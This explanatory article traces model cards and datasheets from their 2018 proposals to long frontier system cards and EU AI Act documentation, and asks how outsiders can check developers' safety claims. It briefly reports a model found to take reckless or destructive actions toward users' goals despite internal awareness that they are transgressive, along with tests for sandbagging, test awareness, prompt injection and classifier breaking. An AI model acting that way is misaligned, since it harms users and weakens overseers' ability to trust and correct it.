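# Model cards and system cards: how far they let outsiders check AI safety claims

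## What model cards and datasheets were designed to do

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained machine-learning model. It describes what the model is for, how well it did in tests and what its limits are. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset, the collection of text, images or records used to train or test a model. The dataset's creators answer a set list of questions about how they made it, what it contains and how others should use it. Both proposals date from 2018. The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish system cards, a longer format that developed from the model card. A system card covers a model together with the safeguards and product around it, and can run to several hundred pages. Model cards and system cards are both called "cards" for short.

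Model cards were designed to stop anyone from using a model on people for whom it did not work. Regulators, journalists and customers now look to them for broader evidence that a model is safe.

### The missing paperwork of 2018

By 2018 a programmer could download a trained model, or use one online through an API (an interface between programs), and build it into a product knowing very little about it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) observed that many datasets came with little or no information about how they were gathered, whom they represented or what uses suited them. They worried most that models would be deployed in the wrong setting, because a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

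Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had recently tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on light-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) cited this case in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and pointed out that such failures had surfaced only after the models were in use and the people affected complained. Buolamwini took up the subject as a graduate student after commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation, if there was any, would not have warned buyers beforehand.

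Gebru and colleagues modelled their datasheets on those used in electronics. Manufacturers supply even the cheapest resistor with a datasheet that gives its operating limits, test results and recommended use. The examples they cite run from 2 pages for a resistor to 56 for a family of microcontrollers. They also give reasons why manufacturers do this, which bear on whether the practice could carry over to AI. Hardware builders will not buy a component without a datasheet. A seller who fails to warn against a particular use may be liable if the part fails in that use. Industry standards also play a role. The International Electrotechnical Commission had about 9,000 in force, including more than ten for resistors alone, some of which specify how to run a particular test.

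The proposals borrowed the datasheet from electronics without most of what gives an electronics manufacturer a reason to fill it in truthfully. Practitioners were already training models on datasets whose limits they did not know, so there was no market pressure to disclose them. Gebru and colleagues conceded that harm from a model may be hard to trace back to a dataset, which weakens the threat of liability. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that machine learning had neither standard stress tests nor a standard format for reporting them.

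### The datasheet's questions

The datasheet has over fifty questions, by the count in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). In the final version of their paper, Gebru and colleagues sort the questions into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid.
- Composition: what each item represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample and of what, what errors the creators know of, and whether anyone could identify individuals from the data.
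- Collection process: how and when the creators gathered the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew and consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what others have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
- Distribution: who may have it, and under what licence.
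- Maintenance: who looks after it, whether there is a list of errors, and how users will hear of changes.

"Datasheets for Datasets" went through roughly two years of revision. The March 2018 draft asked whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. After a team of lawyers reviewed the list, every question about legal compliance was dropped in favour of factual ones. The final version asks whether the creators notified the people in the data, and requests the exact language of the notice. Readers can use that text to form their own opinion instead of relying on a legal opinion from the creators, who have an interest in the answer.

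After trying the list on product teams at two large American technology companies, they also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Creators may skip questions that do not apply, and the authors recommend answering as many as possible rather than abandoning the exercise. In their own sample datasheet, for a well-known set of film reviews that other researchers had compiled, they answered several questions with "unknown". This is more useful to the reader than a blank, which could mean that the question was irrelevant, that the creator could not answer it, or that the creator did not want to.

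Several related proposals appeared in the same year. Data statements, proposed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, added details relevant to language data, such as the language variety and the speakers' demographics. Dataset nutrition labels added statistics, mainly on how the values of each variable are distributed, alone and in combination with other variables. IBM's FactSheets describe the finished AI service rather than the dataset, and record, among other things, whether the datasets behind the service have datasheets. Later papers have added to these forms. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), for example, proposes a few extra security questions for the datasheet.

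### The nine sections of a model card

Gebru and colleagues ended their draft by calling for a "datasheet for models". Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, supplied it within the year. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, and completed two examples. One covers a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that labels faces in photographs as smiling or not smiling.

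| Section | What the writer should give | What the smile-detector card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
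| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of them the writer tested | Tested: gender and age. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting, humidity |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and why the writer chose them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, as a "basic proof-of-concept" |
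| Training data | As much as for the test data, or a minimum where that is impossible | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Charts of the error rates by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Faces and labels come from public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps, and advice to users | No results by race or skin type; only two gender categories |

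In the factors section of a model card, the writer is supposed to list everything likely to affect performance, list what the test covered, and explain any difference. Readers can then see which relevant tests nobody ran. In the smile-detector card, Mitchell and colleagues admit that they have no results by skin type because the CelebA dataset has no labels for it. They knew from Buolamwini and Gebru's work that skin type was a likely source of error.

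### Disaggregated evaluation

The quantitative analysis is the part of the card best able to expose a failure, because Mitchell and colleagues want it disaggregated, with results reported separately for each group of people or each condition instead of as one average.

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 5%. If 100 of those cases come from one group of people and include 20 of the errors, the error rate for that group is 20%. The other 900 cases include 30 errors, a rate of 3.3%. The 5% figure is accurate, but a developer who publishes only that figure leaves out that people in the smaller group are six times as likely as everyone else to get a wrong result.

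Splitting the results makes the groups smaller, and small groups give unreliable rates. For 20 errors in 100 cases, a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true error rates that fit the result) runs from about 13% to 29%, well above 3.3%. Two errors in 10 cases is also 20%, but the interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the difference from 3.3% could easily be chance. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals wherever possible. They also ask for intersectional results, which cover people who share two or more traits, such as older women. These groups are smaller still, but looking at each trait separately can hide a failure. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which the judges found no discrimination against Black women because the company hired both women and Black people. The women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people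 it hired were men who worked in the factories.

A developer must also decide which errors to count. A yes-or-no classifier can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss something that is there (a false negative). *Data Bias and Fair ML*, Hoiem's lecture slides adapted from a 2019 talk by Mitchell, gives an example with patients. Among 500 women, 11 have what the classifier is looking for; it finds 10 of them and raises one false alarm. Among 62 men, 11 have it; the classifier finds 6 and raises three false alarms. Overall, it is wrong in 10 of 562 cases, or less than 2%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 91% for the women but 55% for the men. Reporting accuracy separately by sex would still make the classifier look better than it is, because it is right about 87% of the men, mostly because most of them have nothing to find.

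The smile-detector card puts this into practice, up to a point. Mitchell and colleagues split the results by gender and by age (young or old), as outside annotators had judged them from the pictures. They report four rates:

- the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels as smiling;
- the false negative rate, the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling;
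- the false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
- the false omission rate, the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The card shows error rates for individual subgroups only as marks on charts, without printed figures. The only numbers in its text are a range, 0.04 to 0.14 (4% to 14%), that covers all four kinds of error. The body of the paper adds that the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, and that men overall have a higher false negative rate. A reader can therefore see which groups the classifier fails and in which direction, but has to measure the charts to estimate by how much. Based on the charts, the paper says that the classifier may be a poor choice for a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might even out the errors.

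Mitchell and colleagues' second example card covers a classifier from Perspective API, a service of Google's sister company Jigsaw. The classifier scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. They compare its first and fifth versions on template sentences filled in with words for different identities. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", as some of its users had already noticed, and version 5 did better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have led the team to the problem sooner, which is plausible, but a comparison made after the fact cannot establish it. They also caution that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments.

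These examples show that a card can report unfavorable results. However, they came from people promoting the format, who had good reason to include such results.

### What the authors expected, and what they left to trust

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for practitioners choosing a model, developers comparing their model with a rival's, software engineers building on a model's output, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and policymakers. They also included the people a model affects, who might use the card "to pursue remedies". That use seems the least realistic, since someone refused a job because of a classifier may never find out which classifier it was. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than it serves the people affected.

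"Model Cards for Model Reporting" presents comparison as a main benefit of the cards. Once cards were standard, customers could compare models side by side, and developers would gain by helping them choose. The paper also predicts that cards will change what developers do before release, because anyone who has to report results by group has to look at them first. Gebru and colleagues put even more emphasis on how documentation affects the people who write it. Their 2018 draft suggested an interactive survey that would produce a datasheet automatically, but by the final version they opposed automation because filling in the answers is meant to make creators think, which it can do even if no outsider reads the datasheet.

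Both proposals caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each paper has more than 2,000 citations and that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without a datasheet. This popularity is only weak evidence of how fully developers fill in their cards.

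The model card format gives the writer considerable discretion over what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training data may be proprietary, and in that case ask only for basic details, such as how groups are distributed in it. They say that the section on model details should not force anyone to reveal private information or training techniques. The writer also picks the groups, the measures, the threshold and the test data. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* presents these choices as questions for the evaluator, including whether to be fully, partially or not at all open about the evaluation. Gebru and colleagues foresaw that an organisation might disclose less because a detailed datasheet can expose it to lawsuits and bad publicity, or give away a competitive edge.

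"Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that proposed the model card, says that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". It considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. It therefore describes the card as one tool among many, alongside others such as third-party audits and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

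### Disclosing, supporting and testing

A developer can do three different things in a card, and they give an outsider very different amounts to work with.

Mitchell and colleagues disclose that Perspective API's training data is proprietary and includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. This disclosure informs readers but gives them no means of checking it.

A developer supports a claim by reporting what it measured, on which data, with what result and with how much uncertainty. Readers can then judge whether the evidence justifies the conclusion, but they still have to trust that the developer ran the test as described and reported it in full.

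To test a claim in a way that could contradict it, outsiders need access to the model, suitable test data and enough detail about the method to make a fair comparison. Mitchell and colleagues had this in mind when they asked that evaluation data include datasets open to third parties. The toxicity classifier comes close to meeting these conditions, since both the classifier and the source of its test sentences are publicly available.

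Google's *Face Detection* card describes a model that finds faces in images. Google discloses that the model may miss blurred or badly lit faces, but doesn't say how often. It also claims that recall differs by less than 3% across perceived skin tone, gender presentation and age, and supports this with results on three benchmarks not used in training. Readers can download the raw results and try the model on their own pictures.

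The model's summary scores on the three benchmarks are 0.84, 0.92 and 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, so a company that published only one of them could have chosen a flattering number. Google also describes gaps of similar size in different ways. It calls the demographic gaps of under 3% "relatively small", but writes that recall "varies significantly" with face size, where the card's chart shows a range of 0.91 to 0.94, or about three points. Other benchmarks or thresholds may show a wider spread by face size. Readers can question the wording only because Google published the figures alongside it.

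A claim about face detection is relatively easy to check because the claim is about a measurable quantity, photographs are easy to find, and a wrong answer on a test picture hurts nobody. A developer might use the same kind of document to claim that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) cannot help someone make a biological weapon, which is much harder to check. Publishing the test questions might itself be dangerous, and a model's poor score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Outsiders can therefore be left with almost nothing to test, even when the card discloses a great deal.

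## Collecting the documents that belong to a frontier model

OpenAI at first kept to the short format that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Its model cards for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 were each about a page long. In March 2023, it wrote a 60-page system card for GPT-4. Two years later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 122 pages long, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is 319 pages long.

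Length is a poor measure of how much testing a developer did. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. It runs to just over 210 pages, and its section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) is 49 pages, down from 119. Anthropic may have tested less or repeated itself less, but readers can't tell which from the page count. Even the 319-page card is incomplete by itself, because some of its main safety claims depend on definitions and arguments that Anthropic published elsewhere.

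### From the model to the system around it

Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 had the model itself, so a document about the model described what they had. Most people now reach a frontier model through a company's app or API, where the answers also depend on what the developer adds to the model. These additions may include a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), classifiers that block certain topics, checks on who the customer is, and monitoring after release. GPT-4's card already compared an early version of the model with the version OpenAI launched, so readers could see how far the safety work had changed its answers.

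Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an extreme case because they have the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a request in the Fable 5 app triggers one of the extra classifiers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scores much higher on skills such as writing exploits. A card about the weights alone would have to give the Mythos 5 score, which doesn't apply to the model that almost every customer uses.

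System-level fixes can also apply to fewer products than they seem to. Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and writes that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site, largely dealt with this. A company that builds a chatbot on the API writes its own system prompt, so the fix may not cover its users.

The names of these documents don't help readers tell them apart. In the introduction to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI calls the document "this model card."

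### Inside the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

**Release decision.** Anthropic gives its reasons for release in the summary and in the opening pages of the section on its Responsible Scaling Policy. This policy is the company's published safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for, the results that trigger action and what it will then do. Specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model affects the company's existing risk assessment.

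A developer can base a release decision on reasons outside its framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains in a separate section that the company kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability, and a footnote adds that the framework did not require this. Confirming that a developer followed its framework therefore does not show why it released a model.

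**Tests for dangerous abilities** take up 54 pages and cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risks from misaligned models, and cybersecurity. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

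The evidence combines automated tests, expert panels and small trials. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic calls the exercise the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single test, and infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only three teams of each kind, chance could also have hidden a remaining advantage.

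**Safeguards.** The card has 18 pages on harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias, and 11 on agents, models that act through tools such as a browser. The agent tests include prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Tests of the cybersecurity classifiers appear separately, with the hacking results. They include attempts to break the classifiers by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic concludes that breaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but possible.

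The **alignment assessment** takes up 119 pages, more than a third of the card. Anthropic draws on reports from staff who used the model before release, an automated audit of its behaviour, and measurements of activity inside the network. It found that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity reflects awareness that these actions are transgressive. The last 36 pages cover how reliable the assessment is, including whether the model can detect that it is being tested and whether it might underperform on purpose.

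**Outside testers.** Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. The card has no separate section for outside tests, so readers have to look for them in the others. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model's ability to do AI research, which the card covers in about one page. The UK institute's work appears in four places: hacking ability, resistance of the safeguards, alignment, and how well people can monitor the model's written reasoning. The consultancy Deloitte ran one of the biology panels.

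**General benchmarks.** Another 56 pages report scores in coding, mathematics, law, medicine and other fields. Most of these scores matter more to buyers than to people checking safety claims. But Anthropic also tracks a general capability index over time, and cites the lack of an unusual jump as evidence that AI is not yet dramatically speeding up its own development.

The card also has 34 pages on model welfare, which covers how the model appears to regard its own circumstances. The September card has the same parts in the same order, so the two are easy to compare.

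### The same material at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) cover many of the same topics in a different order. The table shows where to find each topic.

| Subject | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
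| Dangerous abilities | Pages 15–68 | From page 71 | Misuse on pages 21–54; automated AI research from page 74 |
| Resistance to misuse | Pages 65–97 | Pages 7–16, and with the dangerous abilities | Pages 8–12 and 55–62 |
| Alignment and loss of control | Pages 52–56 and 98–216 | Pages 20–70 | From page 63 |
| Outside testing | Spread through the parts | Under the subject tested | Under each type of misuse |

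OpenAI opens the card with a seven-point summary that includes bad news. GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. It is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card spends about 27 pages on monitoring, mostly on whether someone reading the model's written reasoning would notice misbehaviour. The formal assessment of dangerous abilities starts only on page 71. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), it comes much earlier, straight after the account of how the company uses the model internally.

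Google's report treats harmful manipulation as a danger on par with weapons and hacking, and gives it 15 pages. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a short section on influence campaigns. For each type of misuse, Google covers threat models, its own assessment, outside testing and conclusions under nearly identical headings, which helps a checker notice when something included for one danger is missing for another.

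According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the full results are in the safety reports and the model cards summarise them, so someone who collects only the model card will miss most of them. For most checking purposes, the safety report is the counterpart of an Anthropic or OpenAI system card. For Gemini 4 Argon, Dragan and Popa (2026) also published a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on 13 October.

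### What to gather besides the card

Anthropic claims, for example, that Mythos 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The card contains the test results, but the threshold comes from version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic refers readers to "a forthcoming Risk Report" for the remaining danger and how far the safeguards reduce it. That report did not exist when the card came out, so nobody could have checked the whole argument in June.

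A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about the danger from all its current models together. Anthropic says the risk report sets out the overall level of risk, and the card explains what a new model changes. A new model does not always lead to a new risk report. If it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public, the framework requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of the difference, which can go in the card.

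The card is therefore an update to an earlier document, which readers need in order to interpret it. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not raise the risk from misaligned models beyond the level given in a separate document on Mythos Preview. It called that risk "very low" in the body of the June card but "low" in the summary. In September, Anthropic wrote that it now considered the risk "low rather than very low", and referred to its August 2026 risk report for the reason. Recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A reader who compared only the two summaries would see "low" in both and could mistake the September wording for a stylistic correction.

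A checker should therefore put four kinds of document next to the card.

Readers need the version of the **safety framework** that the developer applied, because thresholds can change between versions. Google has published four versions since May 2024. The latest, *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* of 17 April 2026, defines the "critical capability levels" that Google's reports test for. Anthropic notes that its current threshold for risks from misaligned AI differs from an older one on AI research, and that several of its past models would probably have met the new one. Mythos 5 meeting it is therefore no sign of a sudden jump. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU.

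The collection should include the **risk report** that the card cites, any later risk report, and any supplements to them. If the developer has no risk report, the argument about overall risk has to be in the card or the framework, and a checker can note whether it is there.

**The outside evaluators' own reports.** The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates: access on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, updated versions of the model on 6 November, final report on 13 November, and public release on 17 November. In a test on evading screening, an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.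 A checker can learn from the report how long the testers had, what they were testing and what changed as a result. SecureBio published it on 2 December, so anyone who gathered the documents on release day would have needed to check again later.

An outside report may also cast doubt on a card's conclusion without mentioning the card. In its June card, Anthropic based its judgment about automated AI research partly on seeing no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, uses this estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that its next models had still not reached the threshold, which it gave in the card for those models. The disagreement is partly about how to measure acceleration, but someone who read only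 the card might not know that an outside estimate was so close to a doubling.

The documents for one model can include earlier versions of its card, appendices and addenda. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic changed one of the model's safeguards and rewrote the passages about it, so the 9 June and 11 June versions describe different systems. OpenAI added the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card as an appendix on 22 September. A month later it documented GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so someone looking for a card under Terra's name might conclude that it had none. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists recent cards, updates and addenda together and is the best place to start.

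Older cards are also useful for comparisons. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for previous models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch. An improvement of a few points over GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be measured against a later version than the one the original GPT-5.6 card describes.

### Which model, in which setting

A card usually has one or two product names on its cover but includes results from several more versions. Developers often test for dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an early helpful-only version in the expert panels, the trials with people and the automated CB-1 tests, and the final model in the automated CB-2 tests. Anthropic says in a footnote that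 it did not directly compare the two versions but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The CB-1 results depend on this expectation, which is reasonable.

The amount of computing a model uses for an answer can matter as much as the version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users and its capability tests at the highest. The low setting represents most use, and the high setting gives an upper limit on what the model can do. But a customer who always runs the model at its highest setting cannot tell from these safety tests how often it gives unsafe answers there.

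The same problem affects all of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing in parallel. 4o4-ai's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's card, quotes OpenAI as saying it tested Pro separately only "in certain cases", where the extra computing could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Most of OpenAI's claims about Pro's safety therefore come from tests of ordinary GPT-5.5, and OpenAI chose which cases to test separately. Pro customers should look for results that name Pro and treat the others as evidence about a closely related system.

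Test results also depend on which safeguards were on. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests to GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards used in its products, so the products should do better. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group on, so those scores may not hold in a product that lacks them. For every claim, a checker should record the exact model version, the reasoning setting, which safeguards were on and the date of the document. If the card omits any of these, a good first step is to ask the developer about it.

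### When the card is late, thin or missing

In 2025 three leading developers released models without the expected document. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, had voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of their significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group that included xAI made a voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, with an exception for sensitive commercial information.

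Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but didn't publish a card with it. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of both promises. Google had described the release as experimental, although members of the public were already using the model. A short card followed in mid-April. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it meagre, and Google replied that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". According to Fortune, Bankston worried that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same month, was about as short and drew similar criticism.

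OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said that it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The 2023 promise to publish such reports covered models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was covered if "current" meant July 2023, but if it meant the day of release, OpenAI could argue that the model was exempt, since it already sold stronger ones. The second reading lets a developer skip the report for any model that it ranks below the best on the market, even if very many people will use it.

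xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. After researchers at rival companies objected in public, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it had not published the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, six weeks after launch. In it xAI reports tests of the app and API versions "now available to our customers". These results describe the product in August. They are weaker evidence about what people were using in July, because a developer can change its safeguards in the meantime.

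To fill gaps like these, a checker can first look for an addendum or a card for the parent model, then find out whether the developer tested the released version separately. If the card is thin, there may be a longer safety report, as in Google's case. If nothing turns up, the checker can use the safety framework to see which tests the developer said it would run, and ask for those results by name. As Hendrycks's reply suggests, a developer may have run the tests even if it published no card, but without one outsiders have nothing to check.

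By late 2026 the leading developers were publishing much more, and usually on time. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, but its addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra has sections on jailbreaks, health, deception and other subjects from the main card. It published the GPT-6.2 card on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic wrote a full card for Mythos Preview although the public could not use the model. Laws in the EU and California now require some of this documentation. Related documents are late more often than the cards themselves. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra came out 15 days after the model, and Anthropic still had to write a risk report when it released Fable 5.

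## What the EU AI Act requires developers to document, and who may read it

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document every general-purpose AI model they put on the European market, with an exception for some open-source models. Most of this documentation goes to companies that build products on the model or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public is entitled to very little of it. For any frontier model sold in the EU with a published card, there should therefore also be private documentation with details that the card may leave out.

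The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Two classes of model

The wider class is general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Under Article 53 of the Act, their developers must:

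- write technical documentation about the model and its development, with the contents listed in Annex XI, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information listed in Annex XII;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Only the last of these duties produces a public document. Many developers have published a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The first two duties do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless the model belongs to the narrower class.

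The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach so many people or could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models as a whole. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack and theft. Annex XI also requires the developers to document their evaluations and the results.

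### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act states these duties in general terms. In July 2025, independent experts published a Code of Practice that spells out how to meet them. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

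Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. As of August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had announced it would not sign. The Commission writes that most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

A developer that has not signed the Code has the same duties and faces the same fines under the Act, but must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. Based on the chapters it signed in 2025, for example, xAI would not have to use the Code's documentation form, but it would still have to supply the information in Annexes XI and XII. Outsiders can hold a signatory to more, because the Code sets deadlines and lists document contents that the Act does not.

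### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers the information that Article 53 requires. The form marks each item for up to three kinds of reader: the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build on the model.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
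|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it is based on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main design specifications and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
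| Distribution channels | List, with links and level of access | List, with links and level of access | List of those open to them |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Other assets available, such as code or data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy; intended or banned uses; products the model does or does not suit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to integrate the model; hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |
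| Stages and methods of training; reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data; how the developer processed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data; their scope; checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Training time | In days and hardware-days | Range | No |
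| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training; computation for a benchmark task in use; methods of measurement | Yes | Yes | No |

The Act does not require developers to give this documentation to the public. Companies that build on the model should receive the part intended for them without having to ask. The AI Office must request its part, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

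The Form has no field for test results, unlike the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A company could learn from its column which licence and hardware it needs, but not how often the model fails. Many answers can also be short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the whole training process.

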